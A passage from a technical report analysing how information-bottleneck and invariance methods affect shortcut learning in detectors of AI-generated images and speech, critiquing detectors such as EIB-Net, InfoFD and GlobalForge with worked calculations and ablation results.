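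*Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck* (2023) addresses a related problem with the standard objective, which assumes that future inputs follow the training distribution. Under that assumption, if several signals each predict the label well, a code can keep one and discard the rest without penalty. The paper adds a second code for nuisances, penalises any label information in it, and rewards the two codes for jointly preserving the input. Everything correlated with the label should then end up in the first code. In a detector, this would preserve the generative cue, but also the format trace.

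### Adding invariance across environments

A single training distribution lacks the information needed to distinguish a shortcut from a generative cue. One source of that information is data from several environments, or datasets collected under different conditions. Suppose the format trace agrees with the label on 98% of images in one dataset and 70% in another, while the generative cue agrees on 90% in both. The trace should contribute log-odds of 3.89 in the first dataset and 0.85 in the second, so no single classifier that uses the trace gives the right scores in both.

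Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for learning a code on which the same final classifier is optimal in every training environment. According to *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), its success depends on the assumption that spurious correlations vary between environments while task-relevant relationships stay fixed.

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) worked out when compression improves on IRM or ordinary training. Their invariant features correspond to generative cues and their spurious features to shortcuts. The answer depends largely on whether the invariant features are fully informative, meaning they contain all the input's information about the label.

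Their simplest fully informative example has two bits. The first is a fair coin that determines the label, and the second matches the first with some probability p above one half. Copying both takes more than 1 bit. Copying either alone takes exactly 1 bit, but only the first gives zero error. The bottleneck therefore selects the first bit even without IRM. IRM alone can fail here, because a classifier that also gives the second bit a small weight makes no errors in any training environment and fails only when that feature takes unfamiliar values.

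Compression also speeds up learning in this example. With p = 0.9 and a suitable penalty, the ratio of the second bit's weight to the first's falls to at most 0.001 while the ratio under ordinary training is still at least 0.09.

The general theorem guarantees that a bottleneck succeeds in every permitted environment, with or without IRM, under these conditions:

- The label depends on which side of a flat boundary the invariant features fall, apart from random label errors at a fixed rate below one half.
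- The input is an invertible linear mixture of invariant and spurious features.
- In training, the invariant features are bounded and leave a gap between the classes.
- All values of the invariant features that occur in use also occur somewhere in training.
- In training, the spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus independent, bounded noise with a mean of zero.

Ordinary training and IRM alone fail when the spurious features take entirely new values in use. Ahuja and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success if the *invariant* features can take new values and the training classes are bounded and separated by a gap. This severely limits detectors, because an unseen generator may leave a generative cue outside the range that the training generators produced.

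The last condition excludes the two-cue example, where the format trace provides 0.376 bits about the label beyond what the generative cue provides. Ahuja and colleagues give a similar case, in which the label depends on two random bits with some error and a single spurious bit predicts it with a smaller error. They note that the bottleneck would rule out the two invariant bits, because the spurious bit has lower entropy and predicts better. Invariance therefore has to exclude the shortcut in this case.

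The guarantee for partly informative features covers linear regression and requires more than 2d sufficiently varied training environments, where d is the input dimension. IRM achieves it with or without a bottleneck, but compression without IRM fails.

Compression and invariance are both necessary when the data contain both types of shortcut. Invariance excludes copies of the label whose reliability varies between environments, but only compression excludes noisy copies of the invariant features whose reliability stays the same throughout training. Ahuja and colleagues prove that combining compression and invariance works in such a setting with binary features, at least two environments, and codes that only select features.

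In their experiments, the bottleneck was a penalty on the variance of the classifier's output, a simpler stand-in for entropy. They tested it on coloured digits, where colour predicts the label in training but not in testing, and on two collections of photographs.

| Test data | Ordinary training | With bottleneck | IRM | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour adds no label information | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
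| Digits, colour adds label information | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO (objects) | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

The results on the digits fit the theory well. In the second row, where colour is the better predictor, the bottleneck alone only reached chance level on a two-class task, and adding IRM raised accuracy above that. On the photographs, the bottleneck alone did better than the combination. For COCO, Ahuja and colleagues attribute this to the tuning of the two penalties. On a synthetic task with cows, camels and misleading backgrounds, the combination made no errors with three environments but misclassified 43% of examples with six, compared with 2% for the bottleneck alone.

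Neither principle helps if the shortcut is equally reliable in every training environment. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) contains a counterexample in which a spurious feature is always positive for one class and negative for the other in both training environments, and only its size differs between them. The invariant feature takes six values and predicts the label equally well. The trained classifier relies on the spurious feature, so every prediction is wrong when that feature's sign flips in a new environment.

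Detection datasets can easily reproduce this situation. Training on several collections that pair JPEG photographs with PNG fakes, with each treated as a separate environment, would leave the format shortcut intact. Small differences between environments may not be enough to remove it either. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) proves that the gradient penalty commonly used for IRM can fail to rule out spurious features when the environments are very similar and those features give a low loss.

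### Independent nuisances and overfitting

Defenders of the bottleneck can reply that format traces are a special case. Most of what a photograph contains is independent of the label, at least when both classes show the same subjects. A dog's breed, its pose and the colour of the wall take far more bits to describe than a format trace, and the theorem covers all three. Zhang and colleagues rely on this when they write that the bottleneck in EIB-Net "actively discards content-related information". *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) also lists the removal of nuisances among the benefits of compression.

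This reply holds to the extent that subjects are balanced across the labels. If subject matter or style predicts the label, a detector may keep that cue for the same reason it keeps a format trace.

The defenders' other argument is about overfitting. A detector that retains less about each image has less material for accidental patterns, so its performance on training data should be a better guide to its performance on new data. *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015) put the effective size of a code at about 2 to the power of its rate, so that each extra bit doubles it. A later conjecture used the same quantity to limit the generalisation gap, the difference between the expected loss on new data and the loss on n training examples:

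gap ≤ √((2^I(Z;X) + log(2/δ)) / 2n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a code of 45 bits, which Alemi and colleagues found best on ImageNet, and 320,000 training images, the right side is about 7,400. This guarantees nothing for a loss between 0 and 1. *Recognizable Information Bottleneck* (2023) also describes an older bound based on the rate as vacuous in practice.

The conjecture has a deeper flaw, which Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, set out to repair. It treats the encoder as fixed before training, but an encoder that learns from the data can overfit badly while producing a code with a low rate. For a fixed encoder, they proved a much better bound. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is

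gap ≲ √((I(Z;X|Y) + 1) / n).

For the same 45 bits and 320,000 images, this is at most about 0.012, although the omitted factors could make it much larger. The fixed-encoder case applies to detectors that train only a final classifier on frozen CLIP features. If training also changes the encoder, the information the encoder holds about the training set must be added to I(Z;X|Y).

Kawaguchi and colleagues tested the idea on 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100. Networks that kept less information about their inputs tended to have smaller generalisation gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Adding the information in the encoder raised the correlation only to 0.86. They describe compression as one way to control generalisation, but not a necessary one. *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* (2024) disputes parts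 of their analysis, arguing that the bound depends on the entropies of the code and the encoder rather than on mutual information.

Even if the bound is right, it covers only new data *from the same distribution* as the training data. In the two-cue example, a detector that reads only the format trace has no generalisation gap, because on average it does as well on held-back images from the same source as on its training images. In use, however, it does no better than guessing. The bound is even lower for the shortcut than for the generative cue, because I(Z;X|Y) is 0.141 bits for a code that copies the trace and 0.469 bits for one that copies the generative cue.

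## Image detectors built around a bottleneck

Four recent image detectors use an information bottleneck or something called one. They differ in what they are meant to discard, and only two penalise the rate. Each adds components between a pretrained network and a classifier. UnivFD, the CLIP detector of Ojha and colleagues, connects the two directly, which makes it the natural baseline.

### A linear layer on CLIP features

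UnivFD's linear layer multiplies each CLIP feature in the list x by a learned weight, adds the results to a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

Training adjusts only w and b to lower the cross-entropy. With 768 features, that is 769 numbers.

In one sense this is already a severe bottleneck, because the decision depends on a single number, w·x. But training adds no noise to that number and puts no penalty on it, so the cross-entropy alone determines which features contribute to it. If subject matter predicts the label in the training data, features that describe the subject get large weights.

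*NS-Net* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,000 photographs with 1,000 images from SDXL, a text-to-image diffusion model. When SDXL worked from unrelated prompts, a t-SNE map of the CLIP features showed separate clusters of real and generated images. When it worked from captions of the photographs, the two groups were mixed together. Much of the separation in the first case therefore came from what the images depicted. The second case suggests that signs of generation are much fainter in CLIP features than subject matter is. A t-SNE map can hide differences that a linear layer would find, so those signs may still be present.

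### Compressing the features

In *Towards Universal AI-Generated Image Detection by Variational Information Bottleneck Network*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) argue that the features relevant to authenticity are often "submerged" among the many others a pretrained model provides, and that the irrelevant ones lead detectors to learn superficial biases. Their detector, VIB-Net, addresses this problem with a variational bottleneck.

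The KL term penalizes information about the image's subject, so that information should remain only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

Yan and colleagues say VIB-Net targets category interference, the influence of the kind of object in the picture. Compression reliably removes this influence only if each kind of object is equally common among real and generated images. Unrelated prompts, as in the first SDXL comparison, do not ensure this. VIB-Net should therefore work best on data whose subjects are already matched, where it can still stop the classifier from fitting chance correlations between subject and label.

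In a later paper on asymmetric bias learning, Zhang and colleagues, mostly the same researchers, describe another limit. They write that VIB-Net mainly suppresses irrelevant semantic features but overlooks the patterns of particular generators. This follows from the theory. If every fake in the training set comes from two GANs, the marks of those GANs predict the label very well, and a heavily compressed code may contain little else. Once the code contains those marks, a cue that the two GANs share with other generators adds little to the training score. Compression therefore doesn't make up for having so few generators in the training set, and may make the problem worse.

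### Choosing one smooth patch

Before any network processes the image, EIB-Net divides it into 16 non-overlapping patches and keeps only the smoothest one. Zhang and colleagues, who developed EIB-Net, say that researchers who identify camera models usually select heavily textured patches instead.

The smoothness score compares each pixel with its eight neighbours. For a pixel with value p in one colour channel,

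D = |4p − S| + (1/√2) |4p − T|,

where S is the sum of the four pixels above, below, left and right, and T is the sum of the four diagonal ones. The score of a patch is the sum of D over all its pixels and all three colour channels. EIB-Net selects the patch with the lowest score.

The score measures abrupt local changes and ignores even shading, so it isn't an entropy, although the paper calls it "Image Entropy". If a patch brightens evenly from left to right through 256 equally common values, its pixel values have an entropy of 8 bits, the maximum for 256 values. Yet D is 0 everywhere except at the edges, because each pixel equals the average of its neighbours on opposite sides. A fine checkerboard of two values that differ by 1 has an entropy of only 1 bit, but D is 4 at every pixel.

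Sensor grain is an abrupt local change. If the wall behind the real dog has random grain with a standard deviation of one brightness level, D averages about 6 per pixel and channel, compared with 0 on a perfectly smooth generated wall. EIB-Net uses the score only to choose a patch, but such a difference is easiest to see in the chosen patch. The rule can also choose a patch of overexposed sky, in which every pixel has the maximum value. Such a patch scores 0 even in a photograph, and it contains no grain that could identify the photograph as authentic.

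EIB-Net enlarges or shrinks the chosen patch to a standard size and passes it to ResNet-50, which starts from weights trained on ImageNet. Two linear layers turn the resulting features x into the mean and noise level of a 256-dimensional code:

μ = W_μ x + b_μ,

ln σ² = W_σ x + b_σ − 5.

A final classifier uses a random draw, z = μ + σε, to make its decision. The −5 keeps the noise low when training starts. If the other terms are near zero, σ is about 0.08, so the code is almost deterministic.

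The full loss is

loss = CE + 12 JSD + 0.001 KL.

CE is the cross-entropy with label smoothing, which replaces the targets 0 and 1 with 0.05 and 0.95 to discourage overconfidence. KL is the bottleneck's penalty with a standard normal prior. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures disagreement between several predictions, usually for differently altered copies of the same image.

The JSD term may have no effect. The published settings specify one split per batch, which in the usual implementation of this loss means a single prediction per image. The divergence is then zero because there is no second prediction to compare. The paper nevertheless attributes a gain of about 0.9 percentage points to the term, so either the implementation is unusual or the gain has another cause.

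The KL term is large at the start. With σ at 0.08 and means near zero, each of the 256 dimensions contributes about 2 nats, and the total of 513 nats adds 0.51 to the loss. With smoothed labels, a perfect detector can lower cross-entropy by at most 0.49 compared with guessing.

Once training has turned the unused dimensions into noise, the penalty only weakly limits what the detector encodes. Recording which of ImageNet's 1,000 object classes a picture belongs to takes at most 6.9 nats, which in an ideal code would add only 0.007 to the loss. Selecting a single patch probably hides the subject better than the bottleneck does, because a patch of blank wall seldom reveals whether there is a dog elsewhere in the picture.

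Neither step removes traces of the file format. JPEG compression affects every block of an image, including the smooth ones, so the chosen patch still contains evidence of it. One of EIB-Net's training sets is the Stable Diffusion 1.4 part of GenImage, where compression predicts the label. The random crops, flips and erasures used in training do not equalise compression between the classes.

Resizing the patch could even add a size cue. Suppose the 16 patches form a four-by-four grid on images at their original size. A patch from a 512-pixel Stable Diffusion image is then 128 pixels wide and must be enlarged by a factor of 1.75 to reach 224 pixels, whereas a patch from a 450-pixel photograph must be enlarged by a factor of about 2. The two enlargements leave different resampling traces.

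### Conditioning on labels and text

Qin and colleagues return to frozen CLIP features in their detector, InfoFD. They regard redundancy as the main problem: CLIP provides more features than the task needs, which they say hinders generalisation. They also want to use CLIP's text encoder, which represents captions in the same space as images.

They chose this design after finding that meaningless text, encoded with CLIP, was closer to generated images than to photographs. They encoded 1,000 random strings of 30 to 70 letters, averaged the results and measured the cosine similarity between this average and the features of images. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Real captions were also closer to generated images than to photographs, and captions of photographs were even slightly closer to generated images than the prompts for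 generated images were.

Qin and colleagues use "bias" to describe the geometry of CLIP's feature space, which exists before anyone trains a detector. Earlier sections used the word for a tendency to amplify an accident of the training data. Qin and colleagues state that the cause of this geometry is unclear. File format may be part of the cause, since one of their comparisons used photographs from ImageNet and fakes from GenImage. Xu and colleagues found that changes in size and format alone shift the similarity of photographs to phrases about authenticity.

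The gap is largest about halfway through CLIP's image encoder, nearly disappears just after the twelfth of 24 blocks, and stays small to the end. InfoFD therefore takes its features from the twelfth block, whereas UnivFD uses the encoder's final features. This choice alone should reduce the influence of subject matter, because later blocks mostly encode high-level meaning.

InfoFD's theoretical objective extends Fischer's conditional bottleneck with a second condition, the text T that belongs to an image:

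minimise I(Z;X|T,Y) − β I(Z;Y).

The first term is the information that the code contains about the image beyond what is in the text and the label. Taken literally, this objective does not penalise the code for storing the subject of a picture if the caption names it. If the caption is "A dog in front of a wall", recording that there is a dog adds nothing to the first term. An exact version of InfoFD would remove visual details missing from the captions and could keep much of the semantic content that VIB-Net is meant to suppress.

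The trained version conditions on two running averages instead of individual captions, one for text belonging to photographs and one for text belonging to generated images. Individual captions worked poorly as conditions, which Qin and colleagues attribute to the great variety of prompts. In a balanced batch of 512 images, the old average has a weight of two thirds and the new text one third. The condition then contains almost nothing specific to an image, and the method becomes close to Fischer's, with one target for each class.

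Before using the two averages as targets, InfoFD makes them perpendicular with the Gram–Schmidt process. It leaves the first vector, t₁, unchanged and subtracts from the second the part that points in the same direction:

μ₁ = t₁,

μ₂ = t₂ − [(t₂·μ₁)/(μ₁·μ₁)] μ₁.

The subtraction is meant to remove what the two groups of text have in common. For example, if t₁ = (1, 0) and t₂ = (0.8, 0.6), their cosine similarity is 0.8. Subtracting 0.8t₁ from t₂ leaves μ₂ = (0, 0.6), which is perpendicular to t₁. InfoFD then scales both vectors to length 1.

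After this step, the targets are always 1.41 apart, whatever the text. The text determines only their directions, and the image encoder's learned layer can rotate its output to match any pair of perpendicular directions. The captions can affect the course of training, but they seem unlikely to add much information about authenticity to the final code. Using two fixed perpendicular vectors as targets instead would be a useful control.

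InfoFD standardises the features to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then adds Gaussian and uniform noise. The noise is meant to imitate the variation between generators. It also limits the information the features can carry, because standardising prevents the network from overcoming the noise by scaling them up. But the limit is loose. At the published noise level, it is several hundred nats for 768 features, while encoding the label takes only 0.69 nats.

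A learned layer then reduces the features to a 64-dimensional code with its own adjustable noise, and a linear classifier produces the score. InfoFD uses the text and the label only as training targets, so it needs neither to judge a new image.

The loss departs furthest from the theory. A conditional bottleneck would compare the distribution of each image's code with the target for its class, using the KL divergence. InfoFD compares only the average code of each class with its target:

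loss = ‖average code of the class − target‖² + 0.15 × cross-entropy.

Qin and colleagues derive the first term from maximum mean discrepancy, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ. Many of these measures compare the whole shape of the distributions, but the version in InfoFD compares only their means.

This difference determines whether the loss penalises the rate. Suppose that in one dimension the target is 1, and the codes of two photographs are −9 and 11. Their average is 1, so the penalty is 0. The KL divergence from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 would be at least 50 nats for each photograph. The noise in the code can also shrink towards zero without raising the penalty. The codes can therefore identify every image in the training set while the first term of InfoFD's loss stays at zero.

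The reduction from 768 dimensions to 64 is what compresses the code. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they shrink the hidden layer instead of imposing the direct constraints of earlier work. Like any narrow layer, it limits the number of dimensions but not the number of bits.

It also means that InfoFD's β of 0.15 is not comparable with EIB-Net's 0.001. InfoFD applies its β to the label term, so a value of 0.15 means only that the distance between means has a weight of 6.7 relative to the cross-entropy. If that distance were a true conditional rate, 0.15 would correspond to β = 0.87 in this report's convention, which is extremely strong compression.

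### Suppressing local detail

EIB-Net keeps one small region because its developers expect the best evidence to be local. *GlobalForge* (2026) instead assumes that local artefacts such as upsampling grids are fragile and differ between generators, so a detector should rely on relationships across the whole image.

The evidence for fragility includes a test of UnivFD on GenImage, in which a version trained on cropped images lost about 8.8% in accuracy when the test images were resized instead. A version trained on resized images lost almost none. Resizing preserves the subject and the layout, so the cue that failed must have been fine detail. That detail may not have come from a generator, because it could also include JPEG traces, and Xu and colleagues found that two large models learned a format shortcut when trained on GenImage crops.

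The detector begins with DINOv2 or DINOv3, large image encoders pretrained without captions. Training leaves the encoder's original weights frozen and adjusts only small additions to them. The encoder divides a 224-pixel image into a grid of patches, 16 by 16 for DINOv2, and returns a list of features, called a token, for each patch.

Next comes the module named "Local Information Bottleneck". It blurs the grid of tokens by replacing each one with a weighted average of itself and its eight neighbours, then mixes the blurred and original versions:

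output = (1 − α) × original + α × blurred.

In the fully blurred version, each token contributes about 20% of its own average and its neighbours contribute the rest. The model learns α, a single number between 0 and 1, during training. This number is a function of a parameter β, but β here is not a compression weight.

The module is a low-pass filter, not an information bottleneck in the technical sense. It has no random code, KL penalty or estimate of the rate. For α below about 0.91, the blurring weakens fine differences between tokens but removes no information about the image. It is mathematically reversible, so a later layer could in principle recover the original tokens exactly. The loss has no term that favours a high α, so the amount of blurring depends on whether blurring happens to lower the training loss.

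The tokens then pass through an attention layer, in which each token collects information from others. A mask stops each token from using any token within three steps of it, including diagonal steps. For DINOv2, this excludes a square 98 pixels wide, and a token near the centre can draw on 207 of the 256 tokens. *GlobalForge* describes this as forcing each token to gather evidence only from distant regions.

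Despite that description, the classifier can still use local artefacts, because the layer adds the distant information to the token's existing features, which still pass through to the classifier. Those features come from an encoder whose 24 layers had unrestricted access to local detail, and the blurring has already mixed in information from the token's neighbours. The mask probably still helps, since masked attention did better than unrestricted attention in the paper's ablation.

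The training data are another reason for doubt. Each fake is a photograph that has passed through the autoencoder of a latent diffusion model. The reconstruction keeps the original's subject and layout, which prevents the detector from using either as a shortcut but also gives it few examples of implausible global structure, such as inconsistent shadows or a dog with five legs. The two images differ mostly in fine detail, which the decoder changes everywhere. Nebioglu and colleagues found such changes even in the unedited background of repainted photographs. *GlobalForge* may therefore rely on local traces that recur across the image, not on its global structure.

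Its loss is

loss = cross-entropy + 0.01 × contrastive loss.

For the contrastive loss, the developers make a degraded copy of each training image by randomly compressing it as a JPEG, blurring it and changing its colours. The loss falls when the encoder's features for an image are closer to those for its copy than to those for other images' copies. Because both classes undergo the same random degradations, the loss should discourage features that respond to compression.

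However, the contrastive loss also rewards information about the image, which a penalty on the rate discourages. To match an image with its copy among 128 candidates, the features must contain enough information to tell the 128 images apart, which takes up to 4.9 nats. Subject matter works well for this because it survives compression and blurring. The contrastive loss's weight of 0.01 keeps the reward small, but it is ten times EIB-Net's weight on the KL penalty.

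### What each design treats as irrelevant

The detectors share a vocabulary of irrelevant information and shortcuts, but the words refer to different things.

| Detector | What it should discard | What restricts the information | Does the loss penalise the rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | Nothing specific | One linear layer | No |
| VIB-Net | Semantic features unrelated to authenticity | Variational bottleneck | Yes |
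| EIB-Net | Image content | Choice of one patch in 16, then a variational bottleneck with 256 dimensions | Yes, with β = 0.001 |
| InfoFD | Redundant CLIP features | A layer with 64 dimensions | No |
| GlobalForge | Local artefacts | Blurring of tokens and masked attention | No |

VIB-Net and EIB-Net both try to discard semantic content. Their KL penalty is well suited to this as long as that content is balanced across the real and generated images in the dataset.

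InfoFD is meant to reduce redundancy, which is harder to fit into the theory. Two identical copies of a feature contain no more information than one, so the exact rate is the same for both codes and a standard bottleneck doesn't penalise duplication. The variational version does, because it adds up a penalty for every dimension, and a layer with only 64 dimensions leaves less room for duplicates. But removing a feature's duplicates doesn't remove the feature itself, even if it is a shortcut. If several CLIP features respond to JPEG compression in the same way, a compact code can keep one of them and still contain the same information about compression.

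*GlobalForge* classes local artefacts such as upsampling grids and noise residues as shortcuts. This is unusual, because many local artefacts are the evidence that the other detectors are designed to preserve. An upsampling grid is a trace of generation, although compression can erase it and other generators may not produce it. Discarding it may be sensible for pictures that have passed through social media, but doing so loses real evidence in clean ones.

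EIB-Net and *GlobalForge* disagree most clearly about plain surfaces, which EIB-Net looks for. *GlobalForge* reports that its detector tends to mislabel photographs with flat colours or little texture as generated, and attributes the errors to a lack of long-range structure in such images. The detector may instead have learned to associate smoothness with generation, in which case it uses the same cue as EIB-Net despite its design.

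*Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) supports the local approach. It argues that a detector which condenses the whole image into one representation tends to base its decision on the subject, and that representing patches separately weakens this tendency. It tests this by training on images of real cats and generated dogs, then evaluating on real dogs and generated cats. A detector that has learned to recognise the animal will label the real dogs as generated and the generated cats as real.

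That dataset contains a global shortcut by construction, whereas *GlobalForge* rules it out by pairing photographs with their reconstructions. Which restriction is safer therefore depends on the incidental differences between real and fake images in the training data. A detector limited to a small patch is unlikely to learn that the fakes show dogs, but it can still learn that they are PNGs. One limited to global structure should have more trouble learning the file format but would easily learn that the fakes show dogs.

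## How much compression costs in lost cues

A bottleneck can remove traces of generation, which are often faint, along with irrelevant detail. *Structured Local Differential Modeling for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes these traces as artefacts with a low signal-to-noise ratio next to dominant semantic content, and argues that a detector should suppress the content and strengthen the artefacts. A penalty on the rate instead drops whatever helps least, per bit, to predict the training label, and that may well be a faint artefact.

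### Weak cues disappear first

The earlier two-cue calculation extends to weaker generative cues. The table shows the β above which copying each cue into the code no longer improves the exact objective. As before, the format trace agrees with the label on 98% of training images.

| Generative cue agrees with the label | Highest useful β, cue alone | Highest useful β, code already contains the trace |
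|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 0.0024 |
| 55% | 0.007 | 0.0006 |

The trace makes every cue easier to lose, because it leaves little uncertainty about the label for the cue to remove. At EIB-Net's β of 0.001, the bottleneck would discard only the weakest cue in the table, and only if the trace were present. At 0.01, it would also discard the 60% cue.

An encoder can avoid much of this loss by combining weak cues before it compresses them. A majority vote over 101 independent cues, each right 55% of the time, is right 84% of the time. The encoder benefits from keeping one bit that records the vote up to a β of about 0.37, although it would drop each cue alone at 0.007. A low-rate code can therefore depend on many cues.

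Compression trained to reproduce its input rather than predict a label can discard a lot of evidence. *Leveraging Arbitrary Data Sources for AI-Generated Image Detection Without Sacrificing Generalization* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses this discarded evidence. An encoder and decoder learn to reproduce the CLIP features of a single class, such as photographs, and the classifier receives only the reconstruction error. The error separates the classes much better than the original features do, with a Fisher's ratio (the distance between classes relative to the spread within them) more than six times as high.

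### Varying the compression weight

Zhang and colleagues trained EIB-Net on real and generated faces with β at 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. Validation accuracy was 97.17% at 0.001 and 96.75% and 96.86% at the other two settings, though the paper's text and table differ on which figure belongs to which β. Accuracy varied by at most 0.42 percentage points across this hundredfold range of β.

That difference is too small to interpret, since each figure comes from one run and all runs used the same random seed. Changes to the classification loss had a larger effect. Accuracy was 95.60% with plain cross-entropy, 96.25% with label smoothing and 97.17% with the Jensen–Shannon term added. If that term is zero, as the published settings imply, the last two runs used the same loss and the 0.92-point difference between them is noise.

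The validation images also came from the same distribution as the training images, so a detector that lost a generative cue but kept a shortcut could produce an equally flat curve. The sweep stops at 0.01, roughly where errors began to rise steeply in Alemi and colleagues' digit experiment, so it does not show where accuracy starts to fall.

Removing part of an image discards information more reliably than a small β does. In another test on faces, Zhang and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 only the smoothest patch of each image and varied how many patches they divided the image into.

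| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 98.66% |
| Smoothest of 4 patches | 97.86% |
| Smoothest of 16 patches | 98.85% |
| Smoothest of 64 patches | 97.67% |
| Smoothest of 256 patches | 92.65% |

Discarding 15/16 of the image did not reduce performance on this data, and discarding 255/256 reduced it by six points. The cues in these faces are evidently redundant enough to survive severe cropping, at least when the test faces come from the same generators as the training faces.

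### What the bottleneck adds to the rest of the detector

On GenImage, an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 75.06% over the eight generators. Selecting the smoothest patch raised this to 80.62%, and adding the bottleneck raised it to 83.51%. The bottleneck thus added 2.89 points, about half as much as patch selection. This gain might not be due to compression, because the full model also has an added 256-dimensional layer and random noise in the code. A run with both of these and β set to 0 would separate the effects, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one.

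The gain on faces is smaller and less certain. With 20% of the training data, accuracy rose from 95.94% to 97.17% when the bottleneck was added to patch selection. With 5% of the data, it rose from 92.00% to 92.85%. But the paper's supplement lists 97.17% for patch selection with a ResNet-50, the same as the full model. If the supplement is right, the bottleneck added nothing there. The paper also reports two different accuracies for the ordinary ResNet-50 with 5% of the data, 86.69% in one table and 88.10% in another.

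Qin and colleagues ran each version of InfoFD three times with different seeds, so their ablation shows how much results vary by chance. They trained on GenImage's Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and tested on images from all eight of the dataset's generators. The target in the table is the point the loss pulls the average code towards.

| Noise added to the features | Target | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
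|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 91.57% | 2.50 |
| Yes | None | 86.42% | 1.33 |
| No | Standard normal prior | 94.26% | 2.73 |
| Yes | Standard normal prior | 84.65% | 2.84 |
| Yes | Standard normal prior, with class | 93.50% | 2.53 |
| Yes | Text, without class | 72.16% | 2.70 |
| Yes | Text and class (full method) | 97.82% | 0.15 |

The plain bottleneck in the third row scores 2.69 points higher than the first row, about as much as the results vary between seeds. With three runs of each, a 95% confidence interval for the gain is roughly −3 to +9 points, so we can't tell from the experiment whether this bottleneck helps.

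The InfoFD table is also a poor test of compression, because the penalty constrains only the average code and every version has the same 64-dimensional layer. Only the added noise clearly removes information from the features. It lowers accuracy by 5 points without a target and by almost 10 with the standard normal prior. Qin and colleagues say the noise obscures the difference between real and generated images when nothing guides the code towards the classes. Adding the class to the prior restores accuracy to 93.50%, but the simplest version, with no noise and no target, scored nearly as high.

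The full method does better, and its low spread is hard to explain by chance even with only three runs. Captions account for a small part of the improvement. Replacing them with strings of random letters gave 95.52% (standard deviation 0.72), 9 points above noise alone and 2 below the full method. Separate targets for the two classes seem to matter more than the content of the text, as one would expect from the geometry of InfoFD's targets.

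A detector can lose accuracy without losing cues. When Qin and colleagues compressed all test images at JPEG quality 90, the full method's accuracy fell to 75.5%, but its average precision was 94.1%. The detector still ranked most generated images above most photographs, so the scores must have shifted relative to the threshold. The noise in the ablation may have had a similar effect, and the average precision for each row would show whether it did.

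A more basic problem with both ablations is that GenImage links file format to label in the same way in the training data and all eight test subsets. A bottleneck that kept only traces of the file format would improve the GenImage average. Neither ablation matches the formats of real and generated images, so the gains are not evidence that compression removed a shortcut.

### Estimating what the code keeps

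In principle, researchers could measure I(Z;X) and I(Z;Y) to find out what a bottleneck discards. Qin and colleagues plot estimates of both during training and for codes of different widths. Their method appears to keep more information about the label and less about the image than a linear layer or a standard bottleneck.

Mutual information is difficult to estimate for codes with many dimensions. A histogram with ten bins per dimension would need 10⁶⁴ cells for InfoFD's 64-dimensional code, far more than any dataset could fill. Qin and colleagues use diffusion spectral entropy, which compares sampled codes with one another and computes an entropy from the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix. They sample 1,000 images at each stage of training, repeat this seven times, and call the result an approximate substitute for mutual information.

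An entropy computed this way from 1,000 points can't exceed log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The codes of 45 bits and of more than 10,000 bits that Alemi and colleagues obtained on ImageNet could therefore get similar estimates. The estimates can help compare codes below this ceiling, but they don't identify which cue a code contains. Qin and colleagues computed them on the GenImage test set, so "information about the label" includes information from file format.

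A more direct test would be to train small classifiers to recover particular features from the code, such as the JPEG quality or an upsampling pattern, at several values of β. Stojnić and colleagues used such classifiers to find compression traces in pretrained encoders.

### A different width for each recording

Speech detectors face the same trade-off. In *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that no single code width suits all fakes, because a narrow code may lose weak cues while a wide one keeps noise. They say that high-quality fakes contain subtle artefacts that take many dimensions to represent, whereas the artefacts in crude fakes take only a few.

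The detector uses the encoder of Whisper, a speech-recognition model pretrained on 680,000 hours of audio, and leaves its weights unchanged. Five parallel branches compress the encoder's features to 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 dimensions and expand them again. For each recording, a small network called a router scores the branches and mixes the outputs of the highest-scoring few. Whisper's decoder then produces a word that labels the recording as genuine or fake. The next table shows the equal error rate for different numbers of branches. A vocoder is a network that turns a description of speech, such as a spectrogram, into a sound wave.

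| Branches mixed | Text-to-speech | Voice conversion | Vocoder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18% | 3.32% | 6.07% | 3.52% |
| 2 | 3.91% | 4.85% | 8.44% | 5.73% |
| 3 | 0.85% | 1.88% | 3.44% | 2.06% |
| 4 | 0.83% | 1.67% | 3.50% | 2.00% |
| 5 | 0.99% | 2.11% | 4.34% | 2.48% |

Mixing only two branches made the detector worse than having none. Difficulty in training is a likely cause. The cause can't be lost cues, because the detector also passes the original, uncompressed features to the next layer and could have worked without the branches.

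For the same reason, the design is not a strict bottleneck, and its loss has no term penalising the rate. Selecting branches accounts for less than half of the improvement. Even when all five branches are used, so that the router excludes no width, the average error falls from 3.52% to 2.48%.

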